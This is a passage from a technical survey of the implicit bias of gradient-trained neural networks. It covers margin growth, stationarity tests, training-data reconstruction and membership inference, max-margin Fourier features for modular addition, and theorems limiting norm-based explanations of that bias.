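The margin grew 21-fold, as the theorem predicts, while test accuracy fell slightly. But the final network resisted small adversarial changes to both training and test images better than the first one. The margin also rose in a larger network on CIFAR-10 and in networks with biases in every layer, which the theorem does not cover.

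These figures divide the smallest score by the product of the layers' norms. The theorem divides by a power of the total norm, and that normalised margin can rise even when the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a two-layer network has layers of norm 1 and 3, and its smallest score is m times their product. The score is then 3m and the squared total norm is 10, so the normalised margin is 0.3m. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the layers' squared norms fixed, as in the two-weight model abx. When the squared norms have grown to 92 and 100, the normalised margin is about 0.5m, even if neither layer has changed direction. Dividing by the product of the norms still gives m.

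A small dip in the margin does not contradict the theorem, because the guarantee applies to a smoothed margin, log(1/L)/‖θ‖^D, where L is the loss summed over the examples. With n examples and the exponential loss, the smallest score lies between log(1/L) and log(1/L) + log n. For 500 examples and a loss of 10⁻⁶, that range is 13.8 to 20.0.

### When stationarity holds from the start

In a linear model trained from zero, every step adds a positive multiple of each label-adjusted input to the weights. The weights are therefore a positive combination of these inputs throughout training, so the fit in step 3 is perfect long before the limit. The earlier two-point example shows what the other measurements add.

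| Time t | Residual, fitted multipliers | Residual, multipliers set by the loss | Smaller score ÷ larger score | Smallest score ÷ weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 47% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 21% | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 10⁶ | 0 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.992 |
| 10¹² | 0 | 2% | 0.83 | 0.998 |

When the multipliers are fitted, only the scores show how far training has progressed. The third column instead uses multipliers proportional to e^(−qᵢ), the examples' current coefficients in the gradient of the loss. The sum Σνᵢgᵢ then points along the negative gradient, and the residual is the sine of the angle between that gradient and the weights. This version needs only one gradient computation, and it also reveals the lag because the equal-score condition is partly built into the multipliers.

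For a linear classifier with zero residual, the last column is also a lower bound on the margin as a share of the maximum. Let u be the max-margin direction with norm one, and γ its margin. Every label-adjusted input has a dot product of at least γ with u, so w·u ≥ γΣνᵢ. Since w·u is at most ‖w‖, γ is at most ‖w‖/Σνᵢ. The current margin is q_min/‖w‖, where q_min is the smallest score, and ‖w‖² = Σνᵢqᵢ. Dividing the current margin by the upper bound on γ gives the ratio in the table. At t = 1,000, the lower bound is 92% of the maximum, and the actual share is 95%.

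In a deep network, the same calculation applies to a linear classifier that uses the network's current gradients as fixed features. Lyu and Li prove that the limiting weights have the largest possible margin for that classifier, but a network with different features may have a much larger one. The two-neuron counterexample of Vardi and colleagues has zero residual, a multiplier of 2 on each example and equal scores, so it passes the whole test, yet its margin is less than half of what the architecture allows.

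### When only stationarity is informative

Stationarity is harder to satisfy in a deep network because the gradients change during training. The trained weights are the starting weights plus a sum of past gradients, but to pass the test, the current gradients must be able to reproduce those weights.

The depth-two diagonal network with the single training input (1, 0.5) isolates this part of the test, because the equal-score condition holds trivially when there is only one example. The table gives the residuals when training stops at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The second fit uses the change in the weights since initialisation instead of the weights themselves.

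| Initialisation scale α | Residual for the weights | Residual for the change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 7% |
| 1 | 40% | 23% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

At α = 100, the run is in the kernel regime. The gradients have barely changed, so the change in the weights is a multiple of the current gradient, but the starting weights still make up almost all of θ. A large residual for the weights and a small one for their change therefore indicate the kernel regime. At α = 0.1, the starting weights matter much less, and the small residual in the first column shows that the run is approaching the rich limit.

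### Controls

A residual is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random vectors are too weak a baseline, because 500 random directions in a space of 4 million dimensions account for only about 0.01% of a vector's squared length. Gradients on new images account for more whenever the network classifies those images correctly, because θ·gᵢ = Dqᵢ is then positive and each gradient has a component along the weights. A better baseline is therefore the same fit with an equal number of correctly classified images from outside the training set. If those images give nearly the same residual, the original fit mostly reflects homogeneity.

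An early checkpoint, saved soon after the network first fitted the data, shows how much of the fit developed later. A third control is a network trained with another loss. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) cites a result that, in the kernel regime with squared error, the parameters are also a linear combination of per-example gradients, so such a network could have a small residual without any max-margin bias. But its coefficients may be negative, so the fit should still require νᵢ ≥ 0.

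### Recovering training images from the weights

Haim and colleagues used stationarity in reverse, searching for training images that would reproduce a trained network's weights.

The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and learned to tell either odd from even digits in MNIST or animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Each trained on 500 images for a million epochs. The first layer's weights started with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴, about 250 times smaller than the usual value for CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 88.0% on MNIST and 77.6% on CIFAR-10.

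For each network, Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 1,000 candidate images per run. They then used SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, to match each training image with its closest candidate. Dozens of candidates were slightly noisy copies of training images. The training images with good matches were on the margin, as complementary slackness predicts. Smaller initial weights and longer training improved the copies, which also fits the theory.

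Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, counted an image as recovered if a reconstruction matched it with a similarity of at least 0.4. From 500 CIFAR-10 training images, they recovered 40 with a two-class network and 101 with a ten-class network, so the "large share" of images that the method can recover is about 8% in the two-class case. They suggest that networks with more classes have more examples on the margin. Recovery was easier with fewer images. With ten training images, they recovered all of them from wide enough networks. They also recovered some images from a much wider network trained on 5,000.

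The method recovered no images from networks trained with standard initialisation and no weight decay. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a million steps may leave such a network far from a KKT point, even if the gradient of its loss is tiny. With weight decay, the method worked on networks with standard initialisation, and for some values of λ it recovered more images than it had with tiny initial weights.

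Weight decay helps because it produces stationarity by another route. If training reaches a point where the gradient of L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² is zero, with L summed over the examples, then

θ = Σᵢ νᵢgᵢ, with νᵢ = −ℓ′(qᵢ)/λ,

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss on one example. This follows from setting the gradient to zero, and it requires neither a homogeneous network nor separable data. A similar equation holds for regression losses, and Buzaglo and colleagues recovered training images from networks trained with those as well.

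The scores need not be equal in this case. With the logistic loss, an example with a score of 5 has a multiplier about 7.3 times as large as one with a score of 7, but both multipliers are positive. A test of a network with weight decay can check the residual and also whether log νᵢ falls by 1 for each unit increase in qᵢ when scores are high. A small residual alone shows that the regularised loss has almost stopped falling, regardless of the margin.

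### Identifying which examples were in the training set

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) applies stationarity to larger networks by starting with a pool of candidate images, some of which were in the training set, instead of searching for unknown images. It fits one coefficient per candidate so that the gradients, multiplied by their coefficients and summed, reproduce the network's weights. A large coefficient suggests that the network trained on that image. The candidates that were not in the training set serve as a control.

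The main target was a ResNet-18, a network with skip connections, trained on 25,000 images for 400 epochs with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. The pool held 80,000 images, and most of those not used for training came from other datasets. The table shows the share of training images identified when the method wrongly flags 0.01% of the images not used for training, or about five images. LiRA, the method used for comparison, trains many reference models and compares each image's loss across them.

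| Dataset | ImpMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.76% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.86% | 7.90% |
| CINIC-10 | 5.32% | 2.27% |

On CIFAR-10, this means about 690 correct identifications for five false alarms. LiRA did poorly here partly because its reference models used different training settings from the target. When Golbari and colleagues gave it the target's settings and a pool from a single dataset, it identified 7.59% of the training images on CINIC-10, against 3.67% for ImpMIA. Because that pool came from one dataset, ImpMIA's result also shows that it does more than detect which dataset an image comes from. Across all thresholds, the two methods separate training images from others about equally well.

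The coefficients carry information about the training set even in a network outside the theorem's assumptions, but they are less useful as a test of stationarity. Golbari and colleagues fit the weights in blocks of about 150,000, with separate coefficients for each block, whereas stationarity requires the same coefficients in every block. With 80,000 candidate images and their mirror images, a block can have about as many coefficients as weights, so a close fit within it could arise by chance. Agreement between blocks is stronger evidence, and the method gives higher scores to images whose coefficients are consistently large.

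Removing weight decay barely changed the result on CIFAR-10, with 2.93% of training images identified instead of 2.76%. Weight decay therefore cannot be the only source of the signal. The signal could come from convergence to a KKT point, but it could also come from the way gradient descent accumulates gradients from the training examples in any network. If later gradients on the same examples resemble the earlier ones, those examples can have large coefficients well before the weights approach a limit.

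### Different datasets that satisfy the same conditions

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the conditions used for recovery do not uniquely determine the training data. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 0) after training on the single point (1, 0) with label +1. The point's multiplier and score are both 1. The two points (1, 5) and (1, −5), also labeled +1 and each with a multiplier of ½, give the same weights and also have scores of 1. Replacing 5 with 5,000 gives the same result.

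The same splitting works in a ReLU network if the new points activate the same units as the old one, because the gradient is then a linear function of the input plus a constant. A weighted average can also replace two examples that have the same label and activate the same units. Refael and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, valid alternative datasets exist arbitrarily far from the real one if the training inputs do not span the input space. Every point in these datasets can lie on the margin, so knowing the margin does not help identify the real one. The condition on the inputs is easy to meet. For example, 500 CIFAR-10 images cannot span a space of 3,072 pixel values.

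Redundancy among the stationarity equations limits an argument that Haim and colleagues gave for why training images should be recoverable. Stationarity gives one equation per weight, so their CIFAR-10 network supplies about 4.1 million equations for the 1.5 million unknown pixel values in 500 images. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution when many of the equations are redundant.

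Prior knowledge selects the real images. Haim and colleagues started their search at a suitable scale and penalised pixel values outside the valid range. Refael and colleagues tested the effect of varying this knowledge. They trained a network on 500 points on a sphere in 784 dimensions, to a loss of 10⁻⁷, and started the search from spheres of different radii. All the runs reached nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the training data when the starting radius was further from the true one. In a second experiment, they shifted the CIFAR-10 pixel values by a constant that the attacker did not know. A shift of 0.5 left only vague resemblances to a few training images, and with a shift of 5, recovery failed entirely.

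Refael and colleagues also conclude, from a theorem about approximate KKT points, that recovery becomes harder as networks train more fully. If the training inputs lie in a subspace and the stationarity residual is at most ε, the distance over which a point is guaranteed to be able to split grows in proportion to 1/ε. Their experiments vary the attacker's knowledge, not the length of training, and Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved recovery. These findings can both be true, because longer training brings the real images closer to satisfying the equations, which helps a search that starts near realistic images, but also widens the range in which false solutions are guaranteed to exist, which hurts a search that starts elsewhere.

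### What recovery implies about the theorem

Successful recovery of training data is better evidence that the network is approximately stationary than that it is close to the max-margin limit. The objective used by Haim and colleagues leaves out the equal-score condition because an attacker doesn't know the margin. This is the condition that revealed slow progress in the linear example.

Without weight decay, recovery worked with tiny initial weights and failed with standard ones. It improved with longer training, and it worked for images on the margin. The theory predicts that the weights will be nearer a KKT point under these conditions, so together the results support it as a description of small networks in runs designed to suit it. They also suggest that a million epochs may be too few for a network with standard initialisation and no weight decay.

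A failed recovery is weak evidence against the theorem, since the search for images can fail for unrelated reasons. Convolutional networks without bias terms after the first layer meet the homogeneity assumption, but Haim and colleagues could not get their search to work on them. Buzaglo and colleagues succeeded with a small one only after adding weight decay. A researcher who has the training data can avoid this ambiguity by fitting only the multipliers, since a large residual from that fit cannot be caused by a search that got stuck.

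## Predicting the algorithm a network learns: modular addition

Margin theorems usually constrain a network's weights without showing what the network computes. Addition modulo a prime p is an exception. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and return the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) solved the margin problem for this task exactly in a simple network, and the solution is a recognisable algorithm.

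### Addition with cosines

The network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the highest. One way to compute the scores is to place the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, so that adding b becomes a rotation. For any frequency k from 1 to p − 1, the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other c. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 56 for p = 113.

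A network receives a and b separately, so it has to build this cosine from functions of a, b and c. Writing cos a for cos(2πka/p), and likewise for the sines, a standard identity gives

cos(a + b − c) = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b cos c + sin a cos b sin c + cos a sin b sin c.

Neurons that square their input can produce each product in pairs, because

(cos a + cos b)² cos c − (cos a − cos b)² cos c = 4 cos a cos b cos c.

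Two neurons are enough for each of the four products, so eight neurons of one frequency compute 4 cos(a + b − c).

One frequency is enough to get every answer right, but only by a small margin. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. Adding up all 56 frequencies gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

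### The theorem

Morwani and colleagues' network has one hidden layer and is homogeneous of degree 3. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w, and for inputs a and b it adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c. The network's margin is the smallest value, over all inputs, of the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers.

To normalise the margin, they use the L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the neurons' Euclidean norms. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the training set contains all p² pairs of inputs, the largest normalised margin is

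√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

Every network that reaches this margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency. Its three lists of weights are cosines of that frequency with equal amplitudes, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v.
- Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

For p = 113, the theorem requires at least 448 neurons (eight for each of the 56 frequencies), and the largest margin is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

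### Why the margin selects this algorithm

The proof goes as follows:

1. The margin depends on the worst input and the best wrong answer. Averaging the lead over all inputs and all wrong answers gives a number at least as large, and this average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.
2. A neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies of the product of three amplitudes, those of u, v and w at that frequency, provided the phases match. If the neuron splits its squared norm equally between two frequencies, each product falls to (½)^(3/2) ≈ 0.35 of its former value, and their sum is 0.71. Using one frequency is therefore best.
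3. The network with eight neurons per frequency gives all wrong answers the same score on every input. Its margin therefore equals the average lead, which is the highest possible.
4. Any other network with the same margin must also give all wrong answers equal scores. Such scores contain every frequency in equal strength. Since each neuron supplies only one, every frequency must appear somewhere.

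The result is stronger than the general theorem for homogeneous networks because it describes every global maximum, not just a KKT point. But it does not prove that training reaches a global maximum.

### How closely trained networks match

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction with p = 71 and 500 neurons, well above the required 280. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps with an L₂,₃ penalty of strength 10⁻⁴, doubling the learning rate ten times to offset the shrinking gradients. The margin approached the theoretical maximum. Each neuron's input weights ended up almost entirely at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 35 frequencies.

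They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, which the theorem does not cover. Its neurons again covered the frequencies nearly evenly, but each neuron's strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of its power. The algorithm was recognisable, although the weights were not exact cosines.

Both runs used an explicit penalty, so they test Wei and colleagues' theorem about the limit of small regularisation. They are weaker evidence about what gradient descent does without a penalty.

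The same proof method works for sparse parity, where the network must compute the product of k particular inputs out of n, each equal to 1 or −1. With the activation function x^k and at least 2^(k−1) neurons, every max-margin network ignores the irrelevant inputs and gives the k relevant ones weights of equal size. A network with 40 neurons, trained with n = 10 and k = 4, approached this solution.

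Parity is also a case of modular addition with several inputs, because multiplying signs is the same as adding bits modulo 2. The cosine construction extends to larger p as well. With three numbers to add and neurons that cube their input, the expansion has eight products and each takes four neurons, so 32 neurons per frequency are enough. This shows that the construction can compute the right answer, but not that it maximises the margin.

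Morwani and colleagues also extended the theorem to group operations, such as applying one reordering of five objects after another. Irreducible representations, which are the basic ways of writing a group's elements as matrices so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, take the place of frequencies. If the group meets a technical condition, each neuron of a max-margin network uses one representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears. Networks trained on the reorderings of three, four and five objects matched this prediction. For some other groups, the max-margin solution uses only some of the representations.

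### What the proof needs

The proof uses the symmetry of the complete addition table, so it does not cover a run that holds out some pairs for testing. This is a serious restriction, because a network trained on every pair has no new inputs to generalise to. Experiments on delayed generalisation always hold out some pairs.

The proof also depends on the norm. The table compares networks for p = 113 that answer every pair correctly. The first four use groups of eight equal neurons per frequency. The last is a look-up table described by Morwani and colleagues, with two neurons for each of the 12,769 pairs and its weights balanced here to maximize its margin. Margins are shown as fractions of the margin of the network with all 56 frequencies.

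| Frequencies used | Neurons | Margin, L₂,₃ norm | Margin, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 1, 15 | 16 | 8.5% | 45% |
| 1, 4, 7, 16, 28, 30, 49 | 56 | 63% | 179% |
| All 56 | 448 | 100% | 100% |
| Look-up table | 25,538 | 13% | 1.7% |

Under the L₂,₃ norm, the network with all frequencies has the largest margin, as the theorem requires. A network with one frequency has a smaller margin than a look-up table, so cosines give a larger margin only when they cancel at the wrong answers.

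Under the Euclidean norm, the network with seven frequencies has almost twice the margin of the one with 56. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its size, but its contribution to the squared Euclidean norm grows only with the square. Splitting one neuron into two equal smaller ones with the same total squared norm therefore cuts their joint output to 71% of the original, which penalises networks that spread their weights over many neurons. Splitting a neuron at a fixed L₂,₃ norm doesn't reduce the output, and the proof needs this property to combine neurons of different frequencies.

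However, Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow without a penalty moves towards a KKT point for the Euclidean margin. The network in Morwani and colleagues' proof does not maximise that margin, so the prediction that every frequency appears may fail for ordinary training of the same architecture. The calculation doesn't show which network does maximise it. A two-layer ReLU network has degree 2, and the norm that splits do not increase is then the Euclidean norm itself. This fits the even spread of frequencies in the ReLU experiment.

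### Networks that use only a few frequencies

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition and found that they used the cosine method. According to the summary in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the networks represented the numbers with only a few frequencies. The theorem's prediction matches the kind of computation these transformers learned but not the number of frequencies. This mismatch does not contradict the theorem, because its assumptions do not cover transformers with attention.

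The task itself does not require every frequency either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can add correctly with any chosen set of non-zero frequencies, if the phases are random and the network is wide enough. Deeper networks usually have a higher degree, so a Euclidean penalty might favour fewer frequencies in them, as it does in the table. This would help explain the transformer results, but no one has worked out the argument for attention layers.

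A prediction of how many frequencies a network uses also has to account for the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* ranks the frequencies in trained networks by their power in the first layer, then keeps or removes the strongest ones. With p = 31, the networks relied on a small set of the 15 frequencies. A network trained with a different learning rule still relied on its strongest frequencies, but on more of them.

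### Frequencies learned one after another

A theorem about the infinite-time limit gives the set of frequencies a network learns, but not the order in which it learns them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives an order from the training dynamics of two-layer networks with very small initial weights.

At the start, every neuron is too small to affect the output. Each one turns towards a direction that correlates well with the remaining error, and it grows faster the better the correlation. When a neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, the active neurons adjust together until the loss levels off. This changes the remaining error, and the inactive neurons turn and grow in response to the new error until another becomes active. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by plateaus.

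For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues use the squared loss and represent each number *a* by a fixed pattern of *p* values, shifted by *a* places. The network must produce the pattern for the sum. They show that it learns the pattern's frequencies in order of strength, strongest first. The derivation assumes that a group of neurons becomes active together at each step.

In their experiment, p is 20 and the pattern combines frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network has 18 neurons, six for each frequency. Their formula gives the loss on each plateau:

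| Frequencies learned so far | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.56 |
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 1, 3 | 0.31 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0 |

The trained network followed this sequence. Neurons that shared a frequency also ended up with different phases, as the theory predicts.

A neuron's growth rate depends on the cube of the coefficient. If the inactive neurons were equally small before each step, frequency 3 would take 8 times as long to learn as frequency 1, and frequency 5 would take 64 times as long. The actual waits are shorter because inactive neurons keep growing in the meantime. A run that stops on the plateau at 0.31 has removed 95% of the initial loss, but its neurons compute only with frequencies 1 and 3, while a prediction based on the endpoint would also include frequency 5.

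This rule does not explain which frequencies the network learns in the usual version of the task, which represents each number by a single 1 among zeros. All the coefficients then have the same size, so the data do not favour any frequency. Kunin and colleagues expect part of the analysis to carry over to sums of more than two numbers, but leave the details to future work.

### How a neuron picks its frequency

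When the data favour no frequency, the random starting weights determine which one each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with AdamW on the full addition table for p = 23. Each neuron ended on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11.

To explain this, they analysed neurons that square their input and start with very small weights. A neuron initially contains a mixture of all frequencies. Let α and β be the input and output amplitudes of one of them, and let δ be its phase mismatch, which is zero when the phases match as the margin theorem requires. While the weights stay small,

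dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos δ and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos δ.

The frequencies within a neuron don't affect one another at this stage, but a larger amplitude grows disproportionately fast. Suppose two frequencies both have matched phases and α = √2 β, and one starts with an amplitude 10% smaller than the other's. By the time the larger amplitude has grown a hundredfold, it is 12 times the smaller one. A small phase mismatch gives a frequency a similar advantage, so if all amplitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate.

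The squared activation is a simplification, but He and colleagues found good support for it. When they replaced ReLU with x² in the trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used x or x³ instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is what random guessing among 23 answers would give.

Their analysis gives another reason for single-frequency neurons. When all scores are close to zero, minimising the cross-entropy loss is approximately the same as maximising the average lead of the right answer over all answers. Up to a constant factor, this is the average used in the proof of the margin theorem. The preference for one frequency is therefore present at the start of training, not only in the margin limit at the end, so finding single-frequency neurons in a trained network does not show that the network has approached its maximum margin.

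A better test is whether the wrong answers have equal scores. He and colleagues' network passes both numbers through the same input weights, whereas Morwani and colleagues' network has separate input weights for each number. With shared weights and evenly spread phases, the scores peak at the right answer, a + b, with peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. Such a network uses cosines to get the right answers but does not satisfy the margin theorem's equal-score condition.

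*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, proves that, with random starting weights and a small-score approximation to the loss, each neuron almost surely ends on a single frequency or representation. For modular addition, all frequencies are equally likely. If 448 neurons choose independently among 56 frequencies, the chance that any frequency is missing is only about 2%. With 56 neurons, about 20 frequencies would be missing on average. In a wide network, random choice and the margin theorem therefore both predict that every frequency will appear, so finding them all does not distinguish between the two explanations.

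In networks trained on group operations, the starting weights can matter more than the objective in determining which representation a neuron learns. A neuron can reach a higher value of the early objective with a small representation than with a large one. Yet when the group was the reorderings of four objects, more neurons settled on the larger representations. He et al. attribute this to the random starting weights, which have more of their length in the larger representations. A representation by 3 × 3 matrices covers 9 of the 24 dimensions, while one by single numbers covers only 1. But the max-margin network that Morwani et al. construct also assigns more neurons to larger representations, so the neuron counts do not rule out the max-margin account.

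Training a neuron on modular addition does not guarantee that it ends up with a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies one ReLU neuron trained on the full table. From some starting weights, the neuron switches off permanently, and from others it stays active but memorises a single entry. In both cases its weights can end up spread equally over all frequencies, so for p = 113 each would hold 1/56 of the total. Random initialisation produces such starting weights with positive probability. The example lies outside the margin theorems because one neuron cannot learn the whole table and its loss does not go to zero.

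### What the limit fixes and what the path decides

In Morwani and colleagues' setting, the limit determines the scores almost completely. On each input, all wrong answers get the same score, and the right answer scores higher by an amount that is the same for every input. The limit also determines the form of each neuron and the total strength of each frequency, measured by the sum of the cubes of its neurons' norms.

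The limit does not determine how many neurons share that strength, because replacing a neuron with two copies, each 0.79 times as large, changes neither the outputs nor the L₂,₃ norm. It also does not determine which neuron has which frequency, because relabelling the neurons leaves the network unchanged. Those details and the order in which frequencies appear depend on the starting weights and the training path.

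The theorem determines the set of frequencies in a wide network at the L₂,₃ limit, but in a narrow network or a run that stops early, the set depends on the training path. To predict which frequencies such a run will use, a researcher would need to know the strengths of the frequencies in the input representation and, where those are equal, the initial weights.

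## What a formula for the bias would have to contain

For modular addition, we can derive an algorithm from a margin formula, but only for a complete addition table, a particular norm and training in the infinite-time limit. A formula for ordinary training runs would have to cover much more, and several theorems show that some kinds of formula cannot exist even for very small models.

### Results that rule formulas out

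Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied a single neuron with output max(0, w·x), trained by gradient flow from w = 0. Suppose some function R(w) describes the bias, so that whenever training reaches zero loss, it ends at an exact fit whose R is the lowest among all exact fits. They proved that, for a neuron with three or more inputs, R must have the same value at every non-zero w, so it cannot predict which of the non-zero exact fits training will reach.

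The construction uses the training inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. Every weight vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits these data, because the third input then has a negative or zero score and the neuron outputs zero. The shortest of these vectors has s = 0. Training first moves the weights in the direction (120, 20, 0), so w₂ rises, and if γ is positive, the neuron's output on the third input becomes positive too. Correcting this error pushes w₃ below zero. Later w₂ falls towards −1, the neuron outputs zero on the third input again, and w₃ stops changing. The final value of s is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

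Each of these endpoints fits all the datasets, so R must have the same value at all of them. Rotating or rescaling the data moves the endpoints in the same way, which gives more equalities, and enough of these together imply that R is constant.

The ℓ2 norm still works as an approximate formula. The distance from the weights to any exact fit never grows during training, so the final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest exact fit. In the example with γ = 5, they are less than 0.1% longer. The ℓ2 norm is exactly right if the activation function is strictly increasing. According to Vardi's survey, a two-layer ReLU network also reaches the smallest ℓ2 norm if its training inputs are orthogonal and its starting weights meet certain conditions. Vardi and Shamir leave open whether an R that depends on the data in some simple way could work. The dependence has to be simple because otherwise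 anyone could define R after a run as 0 at the weights training reached and 1 everywhere else.

They also considered a network with one hidden neuron and output v·max(0, w·x). For this network, the only property of the solution that an R can capture is that the two layers have equal norms. This result relies on an assumption that they supported with simulations but did not prove.

#### A case in which every norm grows

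In matrix completion, a model fills in the missing entries of a matrix. An earlier conjecture held that a product of weight matrices, trained from a small initialization, finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, gave an example in which training moves every norm away from its smallest value. The training data for their 2×2 matrix give 1 for the top-right and bottom-left entries and 0 for the bottom-right one, and the top-left entry is missing.

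The proof relies on the sign of the product matrix's determinant, which gradient flow never changes if the layers start out balanced. With common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time. When it does, the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries must stay larger than the product of the other two, which approaches 1. As the bottom-right entry goes to 0, the missing top-left entry therefore goes to infinity, even though a zero there would fit the data equally well. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the missing entry exceeds 98 at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 9,900 at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁹.

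As the norms grow, the matrix approaches rank one, so Razin and Cohen suggest viewing the bias as a preference for low rank. Their theorem rules out norms as a general explanation of the bias in matrix factorisation, but not rank or other functions, and it doesn't cover runs that start with a negative determinant. Rank can't replace norms in every setting either, because according to Vardi, gradient flow with the squared loss does not favour low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets.

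#### When a preference does not explain generalisation

In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) asked whether stochastic gradient descent does well on new data because of its bias toward certain solutions. In their setting, the loss on each example is convex, and standard theory already guarantees that the algorithm generalises.

Their first construction is a loss that measures a skewed distance to the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The weights start at zero, and the nearest point on the half-line is (0, 1), but the skew pushes them to the right at first, so with very small steps they end at about (0.19, 1). A second loss, without the skew, leads to (0, 1). Both points minimise both losses, so a regulariser that describes the algorithm on every problem must have the same value at both. A strongly convex regulariser would then have a lower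 value at the points between them, which also minimise both losses, so it would wrongly predict that the algorithm ends at neither point. An extension of this argument rules out every reasonable regulariser that is the same for all data distributions.

Dauber and colleagues then let the regulariser depend on the distribution, but not on the sample. In their construction, most examples affect weights that no other example touches, and each moves its weights to one of two positions at random. All possible endpoints have the same training loss. If there are about as many weights as examples, a very large set of solutions matches the algorithm's output in both loss and penalty. A learner that picks freely from this set can overfit on some problems, so the regulariser alone cannot explain the algorithm's good performance.

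This leaves room for a regulariser that depends on the sample, and for explanations that use more of the structure of a particular problem. When there are far more examples than weights, a bound on the size of the weights is enough to explain generalisation. The loss functions were also constructed to prove the result, so it is weaker evidence about neural networks than Vardi and Shamir's. Gronich and Vardi's theorem concerns Adam, a more practical optimiser, and rules out fixed convex regularisers for some slowly decaying schedules.

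### The requirements

All these results concern functions of the weights that stay the same across datasets or samples. They leave open a formula that also uses the data and the details of training. To be useful for a real network, such a formula would have to meet these requirements:

1. It takes the training time, learning rate, weight decay, initialisation and data as inputs.
2. It holds approximately when its premises hold approximately.
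3. It turns a preference over weights into a preference over functions, and then over algorithms.
4. It settles what the network does on inputs unlike the training data.
5. It makes predictions that someone can check on runs not used to build it.

The formula has to include training time, because in the matrix example the predicted entry grows a hundredfold between two losses that would both count as a good fit. It may also have to include noise. Vardi describes work on diagonal linear networks in which adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step leads to sparse solutions, even from a large initialisation that would otherwise give the ℓ2 solution.

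In some settings, a formula might merge training time and learning rate into one measure of progress. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs at equal training loss and found that most differences due to the learning rate disappeared. Differences due to batch size, network width, the schedule and the strength of Adam's rescaling remained. But the paper measured how training distributes its updates among parameters and examples, and two runs that agree on this can still reach different solutions.

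The second requirement is hard for limit theorems to meet because a small change to the data can alter the limit much more than it alters a finite run. Suppose a classifier has one weight, and the input 1 appears 10,000 times with the label +1. The weight grows forever. If we add a single copy with the label −1, the weight instead converges to log 10,000 ≈ 9.2. Yet when the weight has reached 5, the extra example slows its growth by only about 1.5%. A formula for finite runs should therefore give nearly the same answer for both datasets.

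A bias on weights is hard to translate into a bias on functions because many weight vectors compute the same function. In the two-weight model abx, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the output x. With the training example x = 1, y = 1, the curvature of the loss is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. A preference for flat minima favours the first weight vector, but by itself it does not favour one function over another. Researchers have managed the translation in some special cases. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) shows that, in wide two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed random first layer, training only the last layer acts like a penalty on how irregular the learned function is. Researchers have less often gone on from functions to algorithms, as they have with modular addition.

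The last requirement excludes formulas that can be computed only after the run has finished, such as the weighted margin for Adam, because they can explain the outcome but not predict it.

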